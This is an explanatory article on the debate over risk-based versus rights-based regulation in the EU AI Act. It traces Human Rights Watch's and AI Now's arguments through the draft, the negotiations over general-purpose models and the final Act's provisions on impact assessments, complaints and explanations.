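# Frederike Kaltheuner on Rights-Based and Risk-Based Regulation in the EU AI Act

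## The AI Act's risk tiers and the rights-based alternative

Frederike Kaltheuner is a technology policy expert. She was the first director of the technology and rights division at Human Rights Watch, the international campaigning organisation, and later led work on Europe at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group in New York. She and these two organisations are associated with the argument that the EU's AI Act protects people less well by sorting AI systems according to risk than it would through bans, enforceable rights and redress (a way to complain, get an explanation, have a decision corrected or obtain compensation). Kaltheuner herself has made no known statement on the Act's risk tiers, so the objections to them are Human Rights Watch's as an organisation.

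The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It is risk-based, meaning that legal duties grow with the harm that lawmakers expect a class of system to cause. *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* quotes a recital of the Act that calls for rules fitted to "the intensity and scope of the risks". This approach is meant to limit costs as much as to protect people. Most AI systems do little harm, so requiring the same paperwork for a spam filter as for a credit-scoring system would cost a great deal and protect hardly anyone.

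The debate involves three parties. The provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer, called the "user" in the 2021 draft, uses the system. The affected person is the subject of a decision that the system makes or informs, and usually has no contract with the provider and no say in the purchase.

### The four tiers

The European Commission's *AI Act*, the official overview of the law, shows the scheme as a pyramid with four levels. The top level contains the practices that Article 5 of the Act bans outright. The best-known example is social scoring, in which an authority rates how trustworthy people are in one part of life, such as repaying debts, and uses the rating to treat them worse in an unrelated part, such as travel. The bans apply to both providers and deployers, so nobody may sell or use such a system. Eight bans took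 effect in February 2025, and a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, added a ninth.

The next tier, high-risk systems, is legal under certain conditions, and most of the Act deals with it. It includes software that sorts CVs for recruiters, credit scoring, and the automated marking of exams. Most of the duties fall on the provider, who must examine the data for bias, document how the system works, design it so that a human can oversee it, and meet requirements on accuracy and cybersecurity. The deployer has fewer duties, mainly to use the system as instructed and assign a competent person to monitor it.

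An organisation's duties under the 2021 draft could depend more on whether it was a provider or a user than on what its software did. Human Rights Watch's *How the EU's Flawed Artificial Intelligence Regulation Endangers the Social Safety Net*, a question-and-answer document on the draft, gives the example of a welfare agency that scores benefit claimants for fraud. If the agency wrote the scoring software itself, it was a provider with the full set of duties. If it bought an equivalent product off the shelf, it was only a user and most of those duties stayed with the seller, even though claimants would notice no difference.

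The law requires little more than transparency for limited-risk systems. Human Rights Watch's example from the draft is an advertising display that guesses a viewer's age or gender and changes the advert to suit. The company selling the display had to make sure the display told people they were dealing with an AI system, and the department store using it had to tell customers it was running. All other systems, including the spam filter, are minimal risk, and neither sellers nor users have any duties for them under the tiers.

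That advertising display also shows how much depends on the sorting. The draft put biometric categorisation, the technique behind it, in the limited tier. The Commission now lists biometric categorisation among the high-risk uses. Nothing about the technology had to change for that to happen: lawmakers reconsidered what it might do to people and moved it. Under a risk-based law, a person's protection therefore depends on a classification that somebody else made, usually years earlier and for a whole category of products at once. (The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and so fit badly into tiers that lawmakers defined by use.)

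### A law modelled on product safety

Kaminski and Selbst (2026), in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, describe the Act's core structure as based on Europe's product-safety regime. For toys, lifts, machinery and many other products, EU law sets out essential requirements in general terms, and technical bodies turn them into detailed standards. Before sale, the manufacturer checks the product against the requirements, signs a declaration that it conforms, and adds the CE mark. The product can then be sold in every member state. Authorities monitor products on the market and can order dangerous ones withdrawn from sale.

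The AI Act carries this procedure over to high-risk systems. In the draft that Human Rights Watch examined, providers of most high-risk social security systems could carry out the check themselves, under a procedure called conformity assessment based on internal control. Once a provider had signed the declaration, it could put the system on the market. Providers of systems with biometric features could do the same if they followed the harmonised standards. Human Rights Watch expected two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write those standards. Their members are national standards organisations, and civil society has a small role in their work.

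The drafters had reasons for borrowing the model. The Commission presented its proposal as a way to secure a well-functioning internal market for AI, and the EU's established tool for that is product rules, which set the same requirements in every member state and stop states from adding their own unless the regulation allows it. The model also gives the work to providers, who the drafters thought knew the systems best. A provider knows what data went into a system and how it behaves in testing, while a small employer that licenses the system generally doesn't. A single check before sale can also catch a flaw before it affects thousands of people.

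Product-safety regulation fits AI less well than it fits toys. A toy with a detachable small part is a choking hazard in any home, but whether CV-sorting software harms anyone depends a good deal on the employer's choices, such as where to set the cut-off, whether a person reads the rejected applications, and what kind of job is on offer. The Act's drafters knew this, and the law explicitly aims to protect fundamental rights as well as health and safety. Almada and Petit (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, call it a hybrid of product safety and fundamental-rights protection, and warn that the combination can fail if the structural differences between the two traditions are ignored.

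### Starting from rights

Rights-based regulation instead starts with the rights people hold against anyone who uses a system on them, whatever the system's risk class. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, is largely a law of this kind. *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking* compares the AI Act with the GDPR and treats the Act as a move away from it.

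Under the GDPR, anyone can ask an organisation whether it holds data about them and get a copy. People can object to certain uses of their data, and the organisation must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. They can complain to a national data protection authority, go to court, and claim compensation for damage. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone. People have these rights because somebody is processing data about them, and they don't have to show that the system is high-risk. The GDPR does scale some duties to risk, for instance by requiring an impact assessment before especially intrusive processing, but the individual's rights don't depend on the outcome of that assessment.

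Software that rejects job applicants before any person has read their applications is a high-risk system under the AI Act. Its provider must check the data for bias, document the design and give the employer a way to override the ranking. If the provider doesn't, an authority can require it to fix the product or withdraw it. These steps involve the provider, the employer and the authority, but not the applicant. Human Rights Watch read the 2021 draft as giving individuals harmed by a faulty system no direct claim against the provider and no right of appeal to the authority. The adopted Act gives them somewhat more, including a right to an explanation of some decisions.

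Under the GDPR, the same applicant can immediately ask the employer for a copy of the data it holds on them, and the employer must normally answer within a month. If the software made the decision alone, the employer must also provide meaningful information about the logic involved. Where the law allows such a decision because a contract requires it or the applicant consented, the applicant can demand that a person review the case and can contest the result. If the employer doesn't cooperate, the applicant can complain to the data protection authority free of charge.

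In this case the rights-based route looks plainly better for the applicant, but it works only for people who suspect that something went wrong and have the time and confidence to pursue it. An employer can also argue that the machine did not decide alone because a recruiter glanced at the ranking. One successful complaint does nothing for the other applicants shut out by the same flaw, unless the authority takes the matter further. A proper product-safety check before sale would have helped them all, including those who never learned that software was involved.

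Rights-based and risk-based laws can apply together. The AI Act leaves GDPR rights in place, and both laws apply to the CV software. The disagreement is over whether the AI Act, which mainly regulates providers and bases duties on a list of risky uses, should also have given affected persons strong claims of their own.

### Kaltheuner's career and the Human Rights Watch years

Kaltheuner came to this argument from work on corporate data collection. She was director for corporate exploitation at Privacy International, a London-based campaign group. According to the AI Now Institute, her team's technical investigations of online advertising led to inquiries by regulators. She later held a fellowship at the Mozilla Foundation in 2019 and 2020, according to *Frederike Kaltheuner*, a biography from the German media arts organisation Werkleitz.

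She then became director of the European AI Fund, which pools foundation money for civil society groups working on AI. The fund's *Annual Report August 2020* (2021) dates her appointment to January 2021 in one place and February 2021 in another. The fund's first open call drew 220 applications and awarded €1.55 million to 16 organisations, including Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and European Digital Rights, while the EU was negotiating the Act. The report also identified automated scoring for social security benefits as a use of AI that needed particular attention, and Human Rights Watch covered the subject at length soon afterwards. Kaltheuner also served as special adviser to a vice-president of the European Commission before she joined Human Rights Watch, but the published biographies give no year.

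They give no dates for the Human Rights Watch post either, and the dates determine which of the organisation's documents came out under her direction. She can't have started before the second half of 2021, since the fund's report lists her as its director up to August of that year. NEF (2022), a brochure from the foundation network that hosts the fund, still gives her that title in February 2022, though brochures are often out of date. Human Rights Watch's *Frederike Kaltheuner*, a staff biography that now calls her the "former director", lists articles under her name from 5 May to 16 December 2022. She had left by May 2024, since re:publica's *Frederike Kaltheuner*, a speaker page for that year's Berlin digital conference, lists the post as past and AI Now as current. So she started between autumn 2021 and early May 2022, quite possibly towards the end of that span, and left between mid-December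 2022 and May 2024.

Only the 2022 articles clearly date from Kaltheuner's time at Human Rights Watch. One of them, *Where Are the Techno-Democracies?*, by Wang, Kaltheuner and Brown (2022), questions the claim that American technology offers a democratic alternative to China's. The question-and-answer document, which matters most for the AI Act, may well predate her arrival. The accompanying press release, Human Rights Watch's *EU Artificial Intelligence Regulation Threatens Social Safety Net* (2021), dates it to 10 November 2021. It is also unclear whether she was still in charge in July 2023, when Human Rights Watch's *EU Artificial Intelligence Regulation Should Protect People's Rights* (2023), a call for bans and remedies that the organisation signed with 149 others, appeared. Both are institutional texts, and neither is evidence of what Kaltheuner personally thought.

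In 2024, Kaltheuner was Senior Lead on Europe and Global Governance at AI Now. A later biography, re:publica's *Frederike Kaltheuner*, describes her as a senior adviser to the institute on EU industrial policy and competition, and founder of the consulting firm new possible. She also edited *Fake AI* (2021), a collection of essays on hype and pseudoscience, focusing on systems that do not work as their makers claim.

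### The Act's path into law, 2021 to 2024

- April 2021: the European Commission publishes its proposal, with the four tiers already in it.
- June 2023: the European Parliament adopts its position, with stronger protections for fundamental rights than the Commission had proposed. Social Europe's *European Parliament on AI Act* (2023) reports that the vote upheld bans on live facial recognition in public spaces and on predictive policing. Three-way negotiations with the Commission and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, follow.
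- December 2023: the negotiators reach a political deal on the 9th, after what the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU AI Act* calls a "negotiation marathon".
- August 2024: the Act enters into force, with most of its duties due to apply in stages over the following years.

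## The draft Act, 2021 to 2023: welfare algorithms, bans and redress

Human Rights Watch set out its case against the draft in November 2021, in its 28-page question-and-answer report on welfare. European governments were already using software to check claimants' identity, calculate their benefits and look for fraud, and the organisation argued that the draft would do little for people affected by the software's errors. The report has no named author. Amos Toh, the organisation's senior researcher on AI and human rights, spoke for it in the press release, and the report's footnotes cite three of Toh's articles, so Toh may well have written much of it. Kaltheuner's name appears in neither text, and both may predate her time as director.

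### Welfare software in the Netherlands, Austria and France

Systeem Risico Indicatie, or SyRI, was a Dutch government program for predicting who would commit benefit or tax fraud. It combined employment records, benefit data, debt reports, and education and housing histories, and used a secret method to calculate a risk score. Once it flagged someone, the relevant agency had up to two years to open an investigation. The government used it mostly in low-income neighbourhoods. On 5 February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled against SyRI. According to Human Rights Watch's summary of the ruling, SyRI violated people's right to privacy because they could not find out how it calculated their scores and so could not challenge them. The government stopped using SyRI that April and did not appeal.

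The court found the SyRI legislation incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment*, point out that the court ruled only on the circumstances of the case and did not condemn fraud scoring in general.

Austria's public employment service had an algorithm that predicted a job seeker's chances from gender, age group, citizenship, health, occupation and work experience. People with middling prospects got priority for job-search help and training. People with low prospects got less of both because the service reasoned that it would hardly improve their chances, and they were sent to another agency that deals with problems such as debt and addiction. Researchers and campaigners found that the algorithm gave lower scores to women over 30, women with childcare obligations, migrants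 and people with disabilities. Such predictions may be accurate, since employers do discriminate, but the service could have used them to give these job seekers more help instead of less.

The French case was a software malfunction. CAF, the agency that pays family and housing benefits, updated its software in January 2021 because a new rule required it to recalculate housing allowance every three months. In June it admitted delays or errors for "1 to 2%" of about six million recipients. Human Rights Watch calculated its estimate of at least 60,000 to 120,000 people from that percentage rather than by counting individual cases. One woman in Poitiers found that CAF had deducted €110 from a payment and that she supposedly owed €1,400. A caseworker traced this to a software error but could not correct it in the system. The woman borrowed money from friends and cut back on food.

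### Human Rights Watch's objections to the draft

Human Rights Watch thought the social scoring ban was aimed at a single all-purpose score that determines whether someone can board a plane or get a loan. SyRI and the Austrian algorithm each did a narrower job, so the ban might not cover them. Most welfare software would then count as high-risk.

Human Rights Watch objected that the requirements for high-risk systems addressed technical faults but not policy choices. Its clearest example comes from Britain, which had already left the EU. Universal Credit, the main British benefit, adjusts each month to a person's earnings, and the algorithm counts the wages that arrive within a calendar month. Someone whose employer pays twice in one month appears to earn more, so their benefit shrinks. The government chose this method because it was easier to automate. A check for biased data could easily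 miss the problem, since the software works as the government intended.

The public register of high-risk systems also gave little detail. A reader could learn from it that an Irish company was selling fraud-scoring software in France, but not which French agencies used it or for what. Providers had to publish instructions explaining how their systems worked, except in law enforcement and migration. Human Rights Watch feared that agencies would stretch this exception to cover fraud detection, because a fraud flag can lead to a criminal investigation. Dutch police and prosecutors had been able to request SyRI scores.

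The draft required providers to make it possible for staff to override a system, but it did little to help staff who tried. A version from the week before the official proposal would have let them disregard a system's output without fear of negative consequences, but the Commission dropped that provision. The draft also put no human oversight requirements on agencies that bought their software, although a claimant with a wrong payment deals with those agencies' caseworkers.

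Human Rights Watch asked the European Parliament to ban behavioural scoring by authorities or companies that unduly restricts people's rights, and gave fraud scores based on past behaviour as an example. It also wanted a strong presumption against using algorithms to delay or deny benefits, and a procedure for adding new bans later. Under its proposals, agencies would have to publish a human rights impact assessment before they bought or used a high-risk system. Members of the public could ask an independent body to investigate a system, and people could appeal against decisions made with the system's help.

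Most of these proposals are concrete enough to write into a law. The ban is weaker, because Human Rights Watch criticised the draft's wording as vague but its own term, "unduly", is no easier for an agency to apply in advance.

### France's fraud score under the draft

CAF also has a fraud score, separate from the software that miscalculated housing allowance. Human Rights Watch's *Proposed amendments to the proposal for an EU AI Act* (2023), written with the French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net and the European network EDRi, describes how the score works. An algorithm scores every recipient using hundreds of data points CAF holds on them. CAF uses the scores to decide whom to investigate, and an investigation can end in a sanction.

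The draft's ban on social scoring covered bad treatment in an unrelated context, and bad treatment that was unjustified or out of proportion to people's behaviour. CAF could answer the first point by saying that it used benefit data to police benefits. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), thought it unclear whether the ban covered welfare scoring. They noted that on a wide reading of "context", even credit card records and welfare support belong together, because both involve flows of money. On the second point, CAF could argue that an investigation is a check and punishes nobody. The three groups behind the amendments concluded that neither the Commission's ban nor the Parliament's version would cover the score.

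That leaves the high-risk tier. If CAF built the score itself, it had all the provider's duties and could sign its own declaration of conformity. If it bought the score, most of those duties fell on the seller.

A recipient whom the score wrongly flagged might never learn that it existed. The draft offered no redress to those who did find out. They would have had to use other laws, for example by requesting their data under the GDPR or bringing a human rights case like the one against SyRI. The court ruled in that case about six years after the Dutch parliament authorised the system.

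### The demands of July and October 2023

Human Rights Watch's *EU Trilogues* (2023) reproduces the demands that the organisation and 149 others made in July 2023, as the Parliament, the Council and the Commission began negotiating the final text. The signatories wanted every deployer, public or private, to publish a fundamental rights impact assessment before each use of a high-risk system, and to involve affected people in the assessment. They also wanted all deployers to register their use of high-risk systems in the public EU database, and deployers in the public sphere to register their use of any AI system, whatever its risk tier.

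CAF would therefore have had to declare its score, whether it had built the tool or bought it. The recipient would have had the right to be notified, to receive information, to complain to a national authority and to obtain an effective remedy. Public interest organisations could also have complained in their own name, which matters a great deal for a hidden score because the people it affects are unlikely to start a case themselves.

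The bans proposed in the July statement mostly concerned surveillance, policing and migration. The signatories wanted to outlaw remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, live or after the event, with no exceptions for anyone. They also wanted bans on predictive policing, emotion recognition and the use of sensitive data to profile migrants. They did not ask for a wider ban on welfare scoring.

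In October, Human Rights Watch, La Quadrature du Net and EDRi proposed a version of Article 5 that would have banned AI that rates people's trustworthiness from their behaviour in several contexts or from their personal characteristics, expressly including scores relating to benefits, housing, employment and health. CAF would have had to stop using its fraud score. The software that miscalculated housing allowance would have remained legal as a high-risk system, because it calculates what people are owed and doesn't rate them.

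The groups argued for the ban on the grounds that such systems depend on mass data collection and discriminatory profiling, so procedural safeguards cannot prevent the harm they do. The court cases don't establish this. The Hague court objected to SyRI's secrecy, and a more open version might have passed. Poland had a tool that sorted job seekers into three categories and gave those in the lowest little help. According to Human Rights Watch, Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against it in 2019 because the government had used people's data without legislative approval. The Polish parliament could, in principle, have given that approval.

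A better argument for the claim is that if signs of poverty raised a person's score, the poorest recipients would still face the most investigations, even with a published method, tests for errors and a caseworker reviewing every flag. Some of those investigated would have done nothing wrong, and a careful review might save them from a sanction but not from the investigation. Whether this justifies a ban depends partly on how CAF would otherwise choose whom to check, and the groups did not compare the score with random checks or tip-offs.

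They also argued that the EU should prohibit social scoring by AI in all circumstances, because a score that benefits one person disadvantages another. The same reasoning would justify banning credit scoring, which their own amendments left legal as a high-risk use.

### Kaltheuner on facial recognition and redress

None of the 2022 articles listed on Kaltheuner's Human Rights Watch staff page concerns the Act. They cover data about people seeking abortions, Twitter under Elon Musk, and technology competition with China. Her clearest statement on facial recognition and redress came in May 2023, in *The future of technology*, an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (Wang, Kaltheuner and Klasing, 2023). They urged the United States to ban police use of facial recognition, which they called an unprecedented form of mass surveillance because it lets governments track people's identities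 and habits. They added that biased algorithms could contribute to discriminatory policing.

In the version published by Human Rights Watch, the three argue that people who suffer an injustice often have no remedy, because governments often don't declare that they use surveillance or automation and the systems are hard to understand. Some people never discover that anyone has violated their rights. This closely resembles the organisation's complaint about welfare software, but the article is about the United States and does not discuss the Act. The three also credit a colleague, Tamir Israel, with contributing to the writing, so the views are not Kaltheuner's alone. They write as members of Human Rights Watch, which suggests that she was still there in spring 2023.

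### Is risk regulation itself at fault?

The digital rights group Access Now made the general argument against the tiers in *The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks*, published a few months before the Commission's proposal. The group accepted that companies should assess risks to their own operations, but objected to letting them weigh those risks against other people's rights, since a company that wants to sell a product has reason to play down the dangers. It also warned that harmful systems would end up in the low-risk class. For example, software that guesses gender from a face looks trivial but systematically misclassifies trans people.

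Access Now modelled its proposal on the GDPR. It wanted anyone developing or deploying AI, in any sector, to show through an impact assessment that the system did not violate human rights. An assessment of risk could follow. It also wanted to ban some uses outright, such as remote biometric identification, because in its view no safeguard could make them acceptable.

Daniel Leufer and Fanny Hidvegi later made this case in a law journal article, *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking*, arguing that the Act's move away from the GDPR's model undermines its protection of human rights. Leufer works for Access Now and Hidvegi ran its European policy work for more than seven years, so their article provides little independent confirmation.

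Access Now goes too far when it says that rights cannot be balanced against companies' interests. Courts regularly balance rights, and the right to privacy in the SyRI case allows lawful and proportionate interference. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) proposes to reconcile the two approaches in two steps. The first weighs the harm that a system's purpose could do to fundamental rights against the legitimate aims it serves, and the second quantifies risk. For CAF, the first step would be to decide whether catching fraud justifies scoring every recipient at all, before anyone measured the score's accuracy. Access Now's point about self-interest still holds, because under the draft Act, CAF or its supplier could have signed off on that decision.

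In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper about the adopted Act, Martin Ebers defends risk regulation but criticises the EU's version of it. An earlier version of the paper discloses support from the technology industry association CCIA Europe. Ebers argues that lawmakers drew up closed lists of risky uses based on little evidence. The Commission relied heavily on public consultations and admitted that robust evidence of harm was scarce. A harmless tool for finding duplicate records can fall into the high-risk tier because of the sector it serves, while a health application that doesn't qualify as a medical device may fall outside it. Ebers wants regulators to classify systems case by case, using evidence, and to weigh their benefits as well as their harms.

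But Ebers also concedes much of the rights-based case. He accepts that an act either violates a fundamental right or doesn't, and that risk analysis tends to hide serious harm to individuals in averages. Grozdanovski and De Cooman, in *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights*, likewise observe that the draft dealt with threats to human rights, which are hard to quantify, while older EU risk laws dealt with measurable physical harm. So better evidence would improve the lists, but lawmakers would still have to judge how much surveillance of benefit claimants is acceptable.

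Case-by-case classification also raises the problem of who does the classifying. In July 2023 the negotiators were considering an extra step that would let developers judge whether their own systems posed a "significant" risk. The 150 organisations asked them to remove it and restore the Commission's original process, because companies would otherwise under-classify their products. On this point the rights campaigners preferred a fixed list of risks to a more flexible one.

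Mei and Sag (2025), in *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, doubt that Europe had a rights-based model to abandon. They argue that the GDPR and the AI Act both use rights as tools for managing risk and keeping institutions stable. They say European privacy law grew out of the experience of Nazi and communist surveillance, and that lawmakers wanted above all to prevent a repetition. They argue that Europe's approach needs a defence based on evidence, but don't claim that the American approach is better.

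This is a useful warning against treating the GDPR as purely a matter of principle, but it is mostly about why lawmakers grant rights. A benefit recipient can use a right of access whatever lawmakers' motive for granting it. Mei and Sag themselves accept that the GDPR gives people extensive rights with real enforcement, and cite the €50 million fine that France's data protection authority imposed on Google for inadequate transparency in targeted advertising.

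## The final Act, 2023 to 2024: general-purpose models and rights provisions

The Commission's 2021 draft put a system in a risk tier according to its intended purpose. Software sold for ranking job applicants, for example, was high-risk. A language model like the one behind ChatGPT can rank applicants, write poems or summarise medical notes, but its developer may not have intended any of these uses. Without an intended purpose, the model could not be high-risk, so the duties of that tier applied to whichever company later adapted it for a high-risk use rather than to its developer.

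Uuk (2026) recalls in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit where Uuk runs European policy, pointed out this gap in a public consultation in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. That November, Slovenia, then chairing the Council, suggested treating general-purpose models separately, and France pursued the idea in 2022. In December 2022 the Council agreed that developers of general-purpose systems should meet some requirements, and left the Commission to work out which. Developers would be exempt if they "explicitly excluded all high-risk uses" in their instructions and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse.

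### The April 2023 brief

Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, the executive director and managing director of AI Now, helped lead a group that objected to both the gap and the exit. In *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"*, Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues (2023) argued that the law must cover general-purpose models and put duties on their original developers. According to Mozilla Foundation's *AI Experts Say GPAI Poses Serious Risk*, 57 people and institutions signed the document. Neither Kaltheuner nor Human Rights Watch, where she probably still worked, signed it.

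The group mainly argued that some harms are in a model before anyone chooses a use for it. Models pick up stereotypes from their training data, and some memorise phone numbers, addresses and medical documents. A small firm that builds a CV sorter on top of a model usually can't inspect that data, while the developer can. If the law regulated only the finished product, the developer could profit from the model without being held responsible for its flaws. Mehtab Khan of Yale, one of the brief's lead writers, gave another example in Hendrix (2023), *Experts Urge EU to Regard General Purpose AI as Serious Risk*. A regulator worried about a model that imitates musicians would have to check which recordings the company collected and on what licence terms, because the finished app doesn't show this.

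Gebru and colleagues compared the Council's exemption to online privacy notices, which rarely tell people how companies use their data. A developer could use a line in the instructions to move all liability to firms with less money and less access to the model. Gebru and colleagues also wanted the definition of general-purpose AI to cover more than chatbots, including statistical models that a government could adapt to allocate welfare benefits. They warned against fixing particular tests in law, since a facial recognition model can score well on average and still do much worse on racial minorities.

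The argument is convincing for memorised personal data, which only the developer can deal with. It is less convincing for harms that depend on how an employer sets a cut-off, and the group accepted that downstream firms should answer for those. In the press release, Kak went further than the brief and called on the EU to regulate general-purpose models as "high risk". But the high-risk requirements depend on a known purpose, which a provider needs in order to test accuracy and foresee misuse. Two lead negotiators in the Parliament had suggested something similar for ChatGPT-like systems in March, and the conservative member Axel Voss objected that it "would make numerous activities high-risk that are not risky at all".

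The brief also differs from Human Rights Watch's argument about welfare in that it proposed duties on developers, and none of its five points gave an affected person a claim against anyone.

### The fight over binding rules

The Parliament dropped the idea of treating all such systems as high-risk. In June 2023 it proposed separate duties for foundation models, including an assessment of foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy. Lobbying had been heavy. In *Byte by byte*, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, counted 277 meetings on AI that members of the Parliament registered from January to mid-October 2023. Industry and trade associations had 185 of them, and civil society had about one in ten.

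In October the negotiators considered a top tier for the most capable models, with regular checks by independent auditors. The talks stalled on 10 November. According to Bareis (2023), France, Germany and Italy refused tighter rules for foundation models. The three countries' joint paper proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". This would at first have carried no sanctions, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023).

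In their paper, quoted in TechInformed's *France, Germany, and Italy reach agreement on AI regulation*, the three governments argued that the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such". Microsoft had told the Commission much the same in March. This doesn't prove that the company persuaded them, since France and Germany had their own start-ups to protect, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. The argument was also faithful to the 2021 draft. If risk lies only in uses, the law has nothing to regulate in a model without a fixed use, so the logic of the risk tiers became an argument against regulating the largest developers.

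The December 2023 deal kept binding duties but dropped the independent audits. The Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions.

### The rules for general-purpose models

The provider of a general-purpose AI model must write technical documentation for it and tell the companies that build on it what they need to know. It must also adopt a policy for respecting EU copyright and summarise in public what material it trained the model on. If the model is free and open-source, the provider needs only the copyright policy and the summary, unless the model poses "systemic risk".

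Systemic risk is, roughly, society-wide harm from the most capable models. Providers of these models must also evaluate them, deliberately attack them to find weaknesses, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Providers can do all the testing themselves.

The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as multiplying two numbers). As a common rule of thumb, training compute is about six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. Doubling the parameters while keeping the same data would raise the total to about 1.2 × 10^25 and put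 the model over the threshold.

Smuha and Yeung (2025), in *The European Union's AI Act*, describe the threshold as a measure of data size, which is only part of what it measures. Their objection still holds, because compute is a rough proxy for danger. Models below the threshold can do serious harm, and developers are learning to get more out of smaller models. The Commission can change the threshold, and an expert panel advises on which models to designate.

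Smuha and Yeung count these models as a fifth risk tier, which is fair in that duties still grow with expected harm. But lawmakers classified them by their capabilities, or by the amount of computing used to train them, rather than by their use, as they did with every other product. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter point out in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (2024) that a system with no specific purpose has nothing that ties it to a use-based category.

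The final Act includes most of what the April brief called for. It covers general-purpose models and applies to their original developers. 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) points out that a recital acknowledges these developers' "particular role and responsibility". A disclaimer does not cancel their basic duties. Under another part of the Act, however, if the seller of a finished AI system uses a disclaimer to rule out high-risk uses, it does not have to hand over documentation to a firm that converts the system to such a use.

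These rules give an affected person very little. Suppose a CV sorter built on a general-purpose model marks women down. The model's developer must give documentation to the sorter's supplier. A rejected applicant can read the public summary of the training content but has no other claim against the developer under these rules. If the model is large enough, the developer must also assess systemic risks, which by definition include harm to fundamental rights, but it does this itself and does not have to respond to the applicant.

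### The rights demands and the adopted articles

The applicant's options under the Act depend on provisions that rights groups fought over in the same negotiations. The coalition behind the July 2023 demands, which Human Rights Watch had co-signed, assessed the text of 6 March in Amnesty International's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024). Its named contributors came from EDRi, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and other groups, but none came from Human Rights Watch or AI Now. There is no known comment by Kaltheuner or AI Now on the final text from the months around its adoption.

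The final Act partly met Human Rights Watch's requests on social scoring. Lawmakers extended the Article 5 ban from public authorities to companies, as the group had asked in 2021, but did not add the express ban on welfare scores that it proposed with two other groups in October 2023. The ban also keeps the draft's two tests, on unrelated contexts and on unjustified or disproportionate treatment, so CAF, the French benefits agency, could still defend its fraud score with the same arguments as under the draft.

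The 150 organisations wanted every system on the high-risk list to be treated as high-risk, but Article 6(3) of the adopted text allows exceptions. A provider can decide that its listed system poses no significant risk if the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human review, or does preparatory work. The Parliament's legal service had criticised an earlier version for leaving "wide room to producers to decide autonomously".

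The loophole is smaller than the coalition suggests in its assessment. Pavlidis (2026), in *The EU AI Act and the Rights-Based Approach to Technological Governance*, notes that the exception never applies to a system that profiles people, a limit the coalition doesn't mention. Software that scores applicants on their likely performance profiles them, so it stays high-risk. So does CAF's score, provided it counts as a tool for granting, reducing or reclaiming benefits. A tool that only spots duplicate applications could leave the high-risk tier, which seems right. A provider that uses the exception must give its reasons in the public database, unless it sells to police or migration authorities. The main weakness is that the provider alone makes the first judgement on whether the exception applies, including whether its product profiles anyone.

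Article 27 partly met the demand for fundamental rights impact assessments, which the 2021 draft did not require. The Act requires one from public bodies, private providers of public services, and every deployer that uses AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. CAF would have to write one, but an ordinary employer with a CV sorter would not. The negotiators also removed a requirement to involve outside groups and affected people.

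The coalition mainly objects that deployers must list risks and plan a response, but need not decide whether the risks are acceptable under fundamental rights law. Gauci, in *The European Union's AI Settlement*, compares this with the GDPR's impact assessment. Under the GDPR, an organisation that still finds a high risk after taking precautions must consult the data protection authority before it starts processing data. Under the AI Act, the deployer notifies an authority of the result and can go ahead.

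Public authorities must also register their use of high-risk systems and add a summary of the assessment. This addresses Human Rights Watch's earlier objection that the database would not show which agencies used a system. Private deployers do not have to register, although the July statement had called for that too.

Article 85 partly meets the demand for an effective remedy. Anyone with grounds to think that somebody has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, the body that polices products on sale. Public interest organisations appear to be included, contrary to what the coalition says, because Smuha and Yeung summarise the right as belonging to "natural and legal persons", and an incorporated association is a legal person. But these organisations have no right to represent a victim. The authority must take a complaint into account in its work, but the complainant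 has no right to a decision, and the Act provides no compensation. The demand therefore failed in the part that would matter most to someone who had lost a job or a benefit.

Article 86 partly met the demand for explanations, and this was the clearest gain. A person who believes that a decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the deployer for a "clear and meaningful explanation" of the decision's main elements and the high-risk system's role in it, provided the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Unlike the GDPR's rules on fully automated decisions, Article 86 also covers decisions that a human makes using the system's output. An employer can therefore no longer avoid explaining a decision by showing that a recruiter glanced at the system's ranking. Deployers must also tell people that they are subject to such a system, which helps those who would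 never have suspected it. But the right no longer applies if the system loses its high-risk classification, and an explanation doesn't oblige anyone to change the decision.

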